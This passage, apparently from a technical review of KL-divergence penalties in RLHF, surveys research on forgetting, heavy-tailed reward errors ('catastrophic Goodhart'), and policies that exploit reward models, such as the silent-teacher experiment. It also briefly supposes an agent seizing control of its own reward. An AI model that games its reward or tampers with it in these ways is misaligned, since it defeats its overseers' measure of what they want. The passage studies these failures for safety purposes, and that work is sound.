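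A KL penalty removes some of this waste, which is consistent with the higher proxy reward that OpenAI's penalised runs had at a given KL. Those runs still needed more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, though other PPO settings might waste less. The second term is waste only with respect to proxy reward. Shifts among responses with equal proxy reward can raise or lower gold reward, which may partly explain why RL and best-of-n differ in gold reward even at equal proxy reward.

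### Matching policies by KL as a control

These problems largely cancel out when the runs being compared use the same method. In two PPO runs with similar settings, a similar share of the KL probably comes from changes that don't increase reward, so the run with more KL has usually optimised more. That would explain why OpenAI could fit smooth curves for each method separately, and why policies of two sizes reached peak gold reward at almost the same KL.

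This makes KL useful as an experimental control when the reward itself is what varies. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether a trainer should use the reward model's raw score or some transformation of it. They propose

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The transformed reward is the log of the predicted probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. It flattens out once a response is clearly better than the reference, so training has more to gain from improving poor responses.

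For example, one response might beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy for the raw score multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about ten billion, while the optimal policy for the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.09.

The same λ therefore has very different effects with the two rewards, and comparing them at equal λ would mostly show which run had moved further from the initial policy. Comparing them at equal proxy reward wouldn't work either, because the proxy rewards are on different scales. Wang and colleagues instead estimated which λ would lead to which KL, and chose coefficients for each reward that covered similar ranges of KL. For helpfulness, λ ran from 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward and from 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed one. All runs used PPO on the same small PaLM 2 model for 20,000 steps, by which point they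 had converged.

At every level of KL, policies trained on the transformed reward had a higher win rate over the initial policy than policies trained on the raw reward, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This held whether the judge was a larger PaLM 2 model or a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. The PaLM 2 model is the more independent check, because the larger reward model may share errors with the reward models used in training. In pairs of policies with approximately equal KL, the one trained on the transformed reward had fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. It also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the raw reward encouraged.

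The control is convincing because only the reward differed and the result held across a range of KL values. A single matched pair would be much weaker evidence, because a matching error of a nat or two could have produced the result.

The same experiments included best-of-n, but the researchers compared best-of-n policies with each other at equal n and RL policies with each other at equal KL, without matching the two methods. When they combined helpfulness and harmlessness into one reward, the two methods produced quite different distributions of scores. With best-of-191, at about 4.3 nats, more helpful responses still tended to be less harmless, as they did under the initial policy. RL, at about 14 nats, had shifted to responses with a high combined reward.

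### Forgetting across supervised and RL training

One outcome that KL may predict across methods is catastrophic forgetting, the damage that training on a new task often does to a model's existing abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that the amount of forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the initial and trained policies on the new task's prompts, whether the training was supervised or RL.

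The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO for the language model and a simpler policy-gradient method for the robot, with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. For the language model, the researchers trained dozens of policies with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new task while leaving the old abilities nearly intact. Supervised training did not reach similar performance on the new task without losing some of the old abilities, and the loss was most severe after training on mathematics.

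A toy experiment, small enough to train to convergence hundreds of times, tested what predicts forgetting. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. The experiment then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Because many labellings are equally correct, two policies can both be perfect on the digits but differ in their distance from the initial policy. Suppose the initial policy gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20% for an even digit. Supervised training that teaches it to always answer "0" moves it by log 5, or 1.6 nats, although its answers were already correct.

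On a plot of forgetting against KL, the supervised and RL runs fell on one curve, and a quadratic in KL explained 96% of the variation. Two different supervised labellings gave different trade-offs between the new task and the old, but the same curve against KL. The researchers also ran supervised training on labels that were always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the initial policy. This caused even less forgetting than RL, which is good evidence that RL's advantage comes from the final policy it reaches. Supervised training on an RL policy's outputs also matched that policy's trade-off.

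Other measures did worse:

| Measure of change (toy task) | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL from the initial to the trained policy | 96% |
| KL from the trained to the initial policy | 93% |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute difference in probabilities) | 80% |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 34–58% |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 52–55% |

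The best predictor of lost abilities is the KL divergence in the opposite direction to the RLHF penalty. This makes sense because that direction gives heavy weight to responses the model has stopped producing. The usual RLHF direction did almost as well on the toy task, so a trainer who already logs it could use it instead there. The relation was noisier for language models, where a quadratic fit explained 71% of the variation.

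RL stays close to the initial policy because it learns from its own samples. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives, two that used the policy's current samples and two that used fixed data. One objective in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both objectives that used current samples reached the same accuracy with less KL than those that used fixed data, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. So for the same improvement, RL needs more KL than best-of-n but less than supervised fine-tuning on responses from another source.

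Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that learning from the current model's samples is what protects old abilities. They compared GRPO with supervised training on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's KL penalty hardly changed how much the models forgot, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models also forgot little under supervised training if they generated fresh training data at the start of each pass.

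They are less convinced that KL predicts forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only 27% of the variation in forgetting. Each of their two smallest models learned three tasks in three ways: by GRPO, by supervised training on its own correct answers, and by supervised training on a larger model's answers. In all six combinations of model and task, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But of the two supervised methods, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six cases, which is no better than guessing.

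Comparisons between tasks are worse still:

| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | KL from the initial to the trained policy | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on own answers, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| GRPO, arithmetic puzzles | 34.9 | 0.9 points |

Response length may explain some of this, since total KL grows with length and the tasks call for different kinds of answer. Chen and colleagues also estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so the estimates may be noisy. But noise and length don't obviously explain the failures within a single task.

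*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a counterexample in which an RL model kept more of its earlier ability than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. It attributes this to RL changing the outputs while preserving much of the internal computation behind the old task, which supervised training reorganised more heavily. KL measures only outputs on the prompts used, so it can't detect damage that those prompts don't reveal.

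Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on one task should damage another, and that they haven't tested the largest models. Some researchers already use KL as a proxy for forgetting. *GFT* (2026) uses average KL on the training data, and its benchmark results agreed with the KL ranking. Supervised training had the highest KL and the most forgetting, while GRPO had little of either. KL has mostly been reliable for this comparison between supervised training and reinforcement learning, but when two methods differ less, the only safe way to compare their forgetting is to run the benchmarks.

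### Which comparisons are sound

A comparison at equal KL can establish that method A has more gold reward than method B at 20 nats, however the methods work. This matters if staying near the initial policy is valuable in itself. Concluding that A and B have been optimised equally hard, and that A's reward model is therefore more robust, requires the further assumption that the same share of each method's KL does nothing to increase reward. That assumption is clearly false when comparing RL with best-of-n.

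The assumption that equal KL means equal optimisation is reasonable for runs that share an algorithm, initial policy, prompts and response length limit, but differ in the reward or the size of the reward model. It is weaker when the algorithm's settings change, because a different learning rate or batch size can change how much of the KL comes from noise. A trainer can check the assumption by comparing how much the proxy reward has risen at the same KL, measured in standard deviations of the initial policy's scores. If two runs use the same reward model and one has gained half as much, they haven't been optimised equally.

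A trainer choosing between methods as different as PPO and best-of-n should compare the policy with the highest gold reward from each, using one set of prompts to select the policies and another to score them. The trainer should then weigh the difference in score against the compute each method needs. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward, with the reward model held fixed, is a better way to study how the methods exploit a reward model.

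## When a small KL divergence still permits bad behaviour

Suppose the initial policy recommends a dangerous dose of a drug in one response out of a million, and training raises that to one in a hundred. If the other responses keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

Raising the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a million to 1% can add as little as 0.08 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy, or 0.4% of the total in a run that ends at 20 nats. Over a million responses, the expected number of dangerous answers rises from one to 10,000.

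The cost depends mainly on how common the behaviour becomes, and much less on how rare it was at the start:

| Frequency after training | Cost from 1 in a million (nats) | Cost from 1 in a trillion (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Always | 13.8 | 27.6 |

Averaging over prompts can hide even a divergence as large as the one in the bottom row. If a policy always gives the dangerous answer on one prompt in a thousand and matches the initial policy on the rest, its KL divergence from the initial policy is 13.8 nats on that prompt but only 0.014 nats on average.

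Training should make the behaviour more common only if the reward model favours it, but a slight preference is enough. If the initial policy gives the dangerous answer about one time in a million, and that answer scores 0.46 points higher than all other responses, which score the same, the optimal policy at λ = 0.05 gives it 1% of the time.

A rise of 0.08 nats won't stand out in a training log, so a trainer has to test for the behaviour itself. If the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100 responses, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. Such tests work only for behaviours that someone thought to look for.

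### Rare but enormous reward errors

A very rare behaviour seems able to raise the average reward even slightly only if its score is enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what a KL penalty can guarantee when such scores occur. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and their answer depends on how quickly large errors become improbable.

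A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential, so that for any positive a, however small,

exp(a·t) · P(reward > t) → ∞ as t grows

Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

They prove that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, take all the responses that score above some threshold t, and scale their probabilities up together until they add up to c/t. Each of them is worth more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most

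(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(reward > t) ]

With a heavy tail, the log grows more slowly than the threshold t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, the log grows in proportion to t, so the KL divergence stays near a fixed value.

Take a reward whose probability of exceeding t is t⁻² (for t above 1), and let c be 10:

| Threshold t | Initial probability above t | New probability | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward |
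|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 20 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 20 |

The top row has the same probabilities as the dangerous dose example. In the middle row, the formula gives 0.00016 nats, but the exact figure is 0.00015 because the probability of all other responses falls slightly. The gain is 20 rather than 10 because responses above the threshold score twice the threshold on average. If rewards were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats, and a gain of 20 would require at least 200.

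Gold reward hardly changes. If it is light-tailed, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain, even if gold reward and error are not independent. For Gaussian gold reward with a standard deviation of 1, the square-root ceiling limits the gain to 0.017 points at 0.00015 nats. People would find the policy no better than the initial one, even though its proxy reward has risen by 20 points. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

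The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response. Any distribution over whole responses corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities. The construction preserves the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards, so it adds no further KL.

Heavy tails also break the formula for the optimal policy. That formula divides by the average of exp(r/λ) under the initial policy, which is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every λ. The penalised objective then has no maximum. (Strictly speaking, a limit on response length rules out heavy tails, but the argument still applies if the scores follow a heavy-tailed curve far enough out.)

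### What light tails guarantee

The paper concludes the opposite for cases where gold reward and error are independent and both light-tailed. Loosening the penalty then raises gold reward without limit, provided gold reward has no maximum. In the Gaussian case, if gold reward has a variance of 1, the optimal policy raises gold reward by 1/λ, which is 10 points at λ = 0.1 and 100 points at λ = 0.01. The error also grows, but it doesn't stop gold reward from rising.

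The theorem holds only for tails slightly thinner than the paper's definition requires. Suppose the error has an exponential tail, with probability exp(−2t) of exceeding t, and gold reward is Gaussian with a variance of 1. At λ = 0.51, the optimal policy gains 1.96 points of gold reward, while the average error rises from 0.5 to about 25. As λ falls towards 0.5, the gold gain approaches 2 and the error grows without limit. Below 0.5 there is no optimal policy. This failure occurs at a large KL rather than a vanishing one, but the gold gain is still limited.

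Kwa and colleagues also considered selecting responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If gold reward and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. They also simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. In most cases, the gold rewards had twice the standard deviation of the errors. With normal errors, gold reward kept rising with n. With heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student-t), it rose while the highest proxy score mostly reflected a good response, then declined once that score mostly reflected a huge error. The decline started at an n between about 100 and 1,000 in five of six cases.

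Best-of-n can't reproduce the vanishing-KL policy, though, because it multiplies a response's probability by at most n. With the t⁻² tail, best-of-100 gains about 16 points at a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, roughly 24,000 times that of the policy in the middle row of the table.

To see whether RL could go wrong in practice, they used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later responses repeated it a huge number of times, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. A controller was adjusting λ to hold KL at 0.5 nats, but a policy that often writes this way has probably moved much further than that. If the controller was like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, it could raise λ by only 2% per batch and would need more than 1,000 batches to raise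 it a billionfold. The experiment therefore shows a huge reward overwhelming a penalty, which is a different failure from the one in the theorem.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The same paper tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. The researchers used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were close to a normal distribution, as were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens had a slight right skew and were harder to classify. The researchers found no sign of a heavy tail in the scores for the Llama texts, which matter most because a real initial policy writes text rather than random tokens.

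A sample of 16,000 responses reaches only the top 1 in 16,000. The problem in the worked case comes from responses with a probability of one in a trillion, which a sample of ordinary size would not contain. The researchers therefore searched for high-scoring inputs directly, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise Starling's score.

The best sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the Llama texts. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. Suppose a policy writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Then

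KL ≈ 0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

gain = 0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026 points

(The paper prints both formulas with a minus sign instead of a plus, but its final figures are right.) Using 13.35 nats this way is very inefficient, since with Gaussian rewards the same divergence could raise the average reward by up to 5.2 standard deviations. At λ = 0.05, the sequence would have to score about 67 points above average before the optimal policy used it often.

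The search was short and covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a better optimiser might find worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but also studied an attack that produces extreme scores. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy sent its tokens directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a different vocabulary, so it could search for high-scoring patterns that needn't mean anything. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The target reward model's score kept rising with KL, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell.

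This result is a warning about reward models under attack, not a measurement of ordinary RLHF, because the attack also withheld the prompt from the reward model. It does show that we can infer little about the scores an optimiser can reach from a light tail on ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues also made an ordinary proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. When they trained a policy on this reward with a KL penalty, its gold reward rose and then collapsed. However, they kept the penalty coefficient at 1, while the eighth power turned a score of 3 into 6,561. The penalty was therefore much weaker relative to high scores, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of a heavier tail from that of a larger scale.

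### How serious is the heavy-tail problem?

The theorem proves that harmful policies with high proxy reward and low KL exist, but not that training will produce them. Because the penalised objective has no maximum, many other policies score just as well, and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL both grow, which could also allow gold reward to grow. To produce a harmful policy of this kind, training would also need to sample the extreme responses. If their initial probability is one in a trillion, this will almost never happen unless training on other responses makes them more common.

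A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that presents the argument less formally, objected that extreme scores large enough to affect training should be easy to spot as outliers. The reply was that such policies would be difficult rather than impossible to detect, but that future training methods might use rewards people can't inspect. For current RLHF the objection seems right, and logging the highest rewards in each batch is an easy precaution.

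Bounding the reward of each response limits how much a policy can gain at a given KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy 0.00015 nats from the initial one cannot raise its average reward by more than 0.009. The bound must apply to individual responses, because if a trainer applies a bounded function to the *average* reward, a policy can bring that function close to its maximum with a few extreme responses. The KL penalty then pushes almost all other responses back towards the initial policy.

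Bounding the reward can also introduce errors. A trading agent's profits really are heavy-tailed, and if its reward is limited to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, or a large gain from a huge one. According to the forum post, heavy-tailed errors are likely to be more common in such open-ended tasks than in chat. Its other examples include bugs in physics simulators and judges that a model could manipulate into writing an enormous score.

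A bounded proxy reward does not bound the harm either. If one response in a hundred loses 10,000 points of gold reward, average gold reward falls by 100 points, and the KL divergence from the initial policy may still be only 0.08 nats. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that gold reward is light-tailed. If gold reward and error are both heavy-tailed, almost any combination of the two is possible at a small KL.

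Another approach is to correct the reward model's errors instead of relying on the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared PPO runs on an ordinary reward model and on a pessimistic one, designed not to overrate unfamiliar responses. The KL penalty greatly improved the policy trained on the ordinary model, but the policy trained on the pessimistic model did better without it.

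### Light tails do not explain away overoptimisation

If gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, gold reward should never decline. Yet Gao and colleagues found that it did, and the open reward models appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that gold reward and error aren't independent. Excessive length, for example, can raise the error and lower the gold reward at the same time. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

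Error that depends on gold reward can cause trouble even if it averages zero at every level of gold reward. In one of the paper's examples, gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but makes large, normally distributed errors on those with gold rewards between −1 and 1. A very high proxy score then almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large positive error, so the average gold reward of the selected responses can't keep growing. The paper puts the limit of this average at 0, but it should be 1, because a response at the upper end of the mediocre range needs a smaller error to reach the same score.

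El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure is decisive. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. In that example, the goal falls towards zero as optimisation continues, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A trainer therefore needs to know what the high-error responses are like as well as how heavy the tail is, which means having people judge some of the highest-scoring responses.

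### When the initial policy only predicts good behaviour

The initial policy is a model trained to predict text, and it gives some probability to things that the people it imitates would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable optimiser can exploit this probability. Their argument challenges the assumption made so far that staying close to the initial policy is safe.

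Staying close to a good imitation of trusted people doesn't guarantee staying close to the people themselves. Suppose trusted people never take some action, but a model trained to imitate them takes it 1% of the time, and so does the policy trained by RL. The KL divergence from the RL policy to the model is 0 nats. The divergence from the trusted people to the model, which is the direction ordinary predictive training minimises, is 0.01 nats. But the divergence from the RL policy to the trusted people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action they never take.

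More data will often drive these probabilities to zero in familiar situations, but in a new situation a careful predictor can't rule out behaviour it has had no chance to observe. The paper makes this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

The proof has four steps:

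1. Choose a simple event that has never happened before.
2. For every program that predicts human behaviour, write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. It needs a description of the event, the reward function, a search procedure and a target for the reward.
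4. Because the two programs agree about everything seen so far, no past data can favour one over the other. When the event happens, the high-reward policy therefore still has a share of at least 2^(−Δ) in the overall prediction.

An RL policy can adopt that high-reward behaviour with a KL divergence from the initial policy of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ is 100, the limit is 69 nats, however long the policy continues to act. The policy can imitate the initial one until a suitable event occurs, then diverge by the full amount.

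More human data helps very slowly. Its only effect on the argument is to make the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Bounding the rewards doesn't help here, since the theorem already assumes a total reward between 0 and 1, but the KL divergence needed for high reward doesn't vanish as it does with heavy-tailed rewards. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and nobody knows the value of Δ for a real task, so the theorem doesn't give trainers a safe KL value to use. It also shows only that some high-reward policy is close in KL divergence. Concluding that this policy is harmful requires the further assumption that nearly maximal reward requires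 bad behaviour, for instance because the agent could take control of its own reward.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. In each 256-token episode, an RL policy based on Mixtral wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were.

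The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty but couldn't tune it. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, but a larger penalty prevented learning. They therefore built a policy network that took the remaining KL allowance as an input and limited its changes accordingly. They trained three policies with an allowance of 20 nats per episode and four with 10 nats, but discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

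The policies learned to produce empty lines. When the teacher's line was empty, the student tended to reply with an empty line too, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. The policies allowed 20 nats of KL divergence used enough of it early on to establish an exchange of empty lines, and they also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. The policies allowed 10 nats couldn't force this exchange, but they achieved it some of the time.

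Staying silent adds little KL divergence because a language model assigns a high probability to a pattern continuing. Suppose, for example, that Mixtral gives the first empty line a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 10 and the third 1 in 2. A policy that always stays silent adds 6.9, 2.3 and 0.7 nats for these lines, or 9.9 in total. If each later empty line has a probability of 95%, the next 20 add only about 1 nat altogether.

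A small KL per token can therefore accompany a complete change in behaviour. When the researchers doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the total KL allowance the same, the average KL per token halved. The share of empty lines stayed about the same with an allowance of 10 nats and rose with 20. They recommend monitoring total KL instead of KL per token, which seems right when one early choice can determine the rest of a response.

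GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts and judged the original Mixtral better than the 10-nat policies 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policies 89% of the time. This harm is mild, but many RLHF runs reach a larger KL divergence than these policies were allowed.

The researchers argue that the policies moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. A KL of 10 nats could correspond to selecting one conversation in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers repeatedly gives a student empty replies. This is plausible, but nobody counted how often real teachers do this. Web text also includes blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so Mixtral may have been predicting its data quite well. If so, the weakness was treating a model of web text as a model of good teachers.

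The experiment supports the claim that RL can amplify simple behaviours that an imitator hasn't ruled out. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general. It also uses only one task and one initial model. A model fine-tuned on good dialogues might give the first empty line a much lower probability, so starting the pattern would add more to the KL divergence, but later empty lines might still add little.

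### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the reference policy. Suppose that, under three plausible hypotheses, a trusted person would take an action 1%, 0.1% and 0% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator with equal confidence in all three gives the action a probability of 0.37%, and an RL policy can raise that to 50% with a KL divergence of about 2.1 nats. Their pessimistic imitator uses the lowest figure, 0%, so any policy that might take the action incurs an infinite KL penalty.

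The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. This leaves some probability unassigned, which becomes the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the trusted person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than that person would. A limit on KL from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on KL from the person.

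Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all its members could miss the same possibility. The constraint could also prevent useful behaviour that no person would have thought of.

That drawback was readers' main objection to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong. One reader wrote that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another said people could recognise a cure for malaria as good even if the steps towards it were unlike anything they would do. A third compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through tiny changes, and suggested penalising unusual behaviour in summaries of a response as well as in its tokens. A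 summary such as "the teacher never answers" would look odd even when each empty line looks likely, but the reader offered this as an untested idea.

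## Choosing another divergence or constraint

Training can raise the frequency of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in a hundred while adding only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. A trainer who wants a measure more sensitive to such a change can replace KL with another divergence or constrain the policy in some other way.

### One policy, several readings

The measures in this family all depend on the density ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. KL averages the log of this ratio over the trained policy's responses, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

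χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average of [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] − 1

For best-of-n sampling, the density from the earlier derivation, n·uⁿ⁻¹, gives a chi-squared divergence of at most n²/(2n − 1) − 1. At n = 1,000 this is 499, while the KL divergence is at most 5.9 nats. (Some papers put a factor of ½ in the definition, which turns 499 into 250.)

| Change from the initial policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest density ratio | KL in the opposite direction (nats) |
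|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 (upper limits) | 5.9 | 499 | 1,000 | 992 |
| Only the best 1% of responses remain | 4.6 | 99 | 100 | infinite |
| One behaviour goes from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| One behaviour goes from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 100 | 10 million | 0.00001 |

The policy in the bottom row has hardly moved as measured by KL, but its largest density ratio is higher than any other policy's. When the trained policy writes a response that has become 1,000 times as probable, that response enters the KL average as 6.9 and the chi-squared average as 999. KL in the opposite direction mostly penalises the policy for no longer giving responses it used to give, so it is even less sensitive than ordinary KL to a rare behaviour becoming more common.

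### Why chi-squared tracks reward-model error

A reward model learns mostly from the initial policy's responses, so its errors there are usually small. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask how large they can become on the trained policy's responses. Let ε be the root-mean-square error under the initial policy. The average error under the trained policy is the initial policy's average of the density ratio times the error, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

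average error under π ≤ ε · √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀) )

(Their version uses pairs of responses, because only gaps in score matter.)

Suppose the reward model overrates the dangerous answer by 100 points and scores everything else correctly. If the answer's frequency is one in a million before training, ε is 0.1. When training raises the frequency to 1 in 100, the average error becomes 1 point, just under the limit of 0.1 × √101. In the bottom row of the table, an answer overrated by 100,000 points would also give an ε of 0.1 and an average error of 1 point after training. Chi-squared is 100 in both cases, but the KL values differ by a factor of about 500. KL gives a comparable limit only if the errors are light-tailed.

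The limit describes the worst case, in which the errors concentrate on the responses that training has made more common, so a policy with a large chi-squared divergence may do no harm.

### A guarantee, and what it assumes

Huang and colleagues turn this inequality into a training method, χPO, which changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) and clips the resulting differences. This amounts to penalising KL plus half the chi-squared divergence.

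Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any rival policy one cares to name. With N human comparisons, the trained policy's gold reward falls short of the rival's by at most a constant times

√( (1 + χ² of the rival) / N )

Getting within a given margin of best-of-1,000's performance may take 500 times as many comparisons as getting equally close to the initial policy's. Methods such as DPO lack this guarantee, and their shortfall can depend on the policy that the data cover worst, even if nobody would want that policy.

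The proof assumes that the initial policy wrote the compared responses, that preferences follow the logistic model used to train reward models, and that gold rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R_max. The language model must also be able to represent the optimum of the penalised objective, and the rewards implied by its probabilities must be bounded. λ has to suit the chosen rival, and the researchers don't know how to find the best value from data. The formula's constant grows like exp(2R_max), which is about 22,000 at R_max = 5, so a trainer can't use the formula to work out how many comparisons to collect. The same paper proves that no algorithm can offer this kind of guarantee if preferences can be circular, so that no score explains them.

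An example adapted from the paper shows the difference from KL. The initial policy gives a decent response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.05% of the time, and worthless ones otherwise. The decent response has a gold reward of 0.5, one rare response has 1, and everything else has 0. Among 1,000 comparisons there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears, which leaves the reward model to guess which one is excellent. Suppose it guesses wrong. The optimal policies are then:

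| λ | KL penalty: share of the overrated response | KL penalty: gold reward | KL plus half chi-squared: share of the overrated response | KL plus half chi-squared: gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 0.00 | 4.9% | 0.48 |

The initial policy's gold reward is 0.25. A KL penalty does well at λ = 0.15 but very badly at 0.05, while the mixed penalty works at all three values. They differ because the mixed penalty limits the density ratio of its optimal policy to roughly 1 + R_max/λ, whereas a KL penalty allows up to about exp(R_max/λ). At λ = 0.05 and R_max = 1, these limits are 21 and 485 million. The paper also has a more elaborate construction in which no KL coefficient works.

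In experiments, χPO also tolerated a badly chosen λ better than DPO did. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. At λ = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the win rates were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference within the noise. After four passes, they were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. At λ = 0.005, the win rates after four passes were 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO.

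These comparisons are at equal λ, not at equal KL. χPO has DPO's penalty and another on top, so it stayed much closer to the initial policy. Part of its advantage may therefore be the early-stopping effect that Gao and colleagues found for KL penalties in PPO. The best results of the two methods were nearly the same, so the experiment doesn't establish that χPO achieves higher gold reward at the same KL. It shows that χPO degrades less when trained too long or with too small a coefficient. χPO adds negligible computation, because DPO already computes the necessary probabilities.

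### Correlated proxies and visited states

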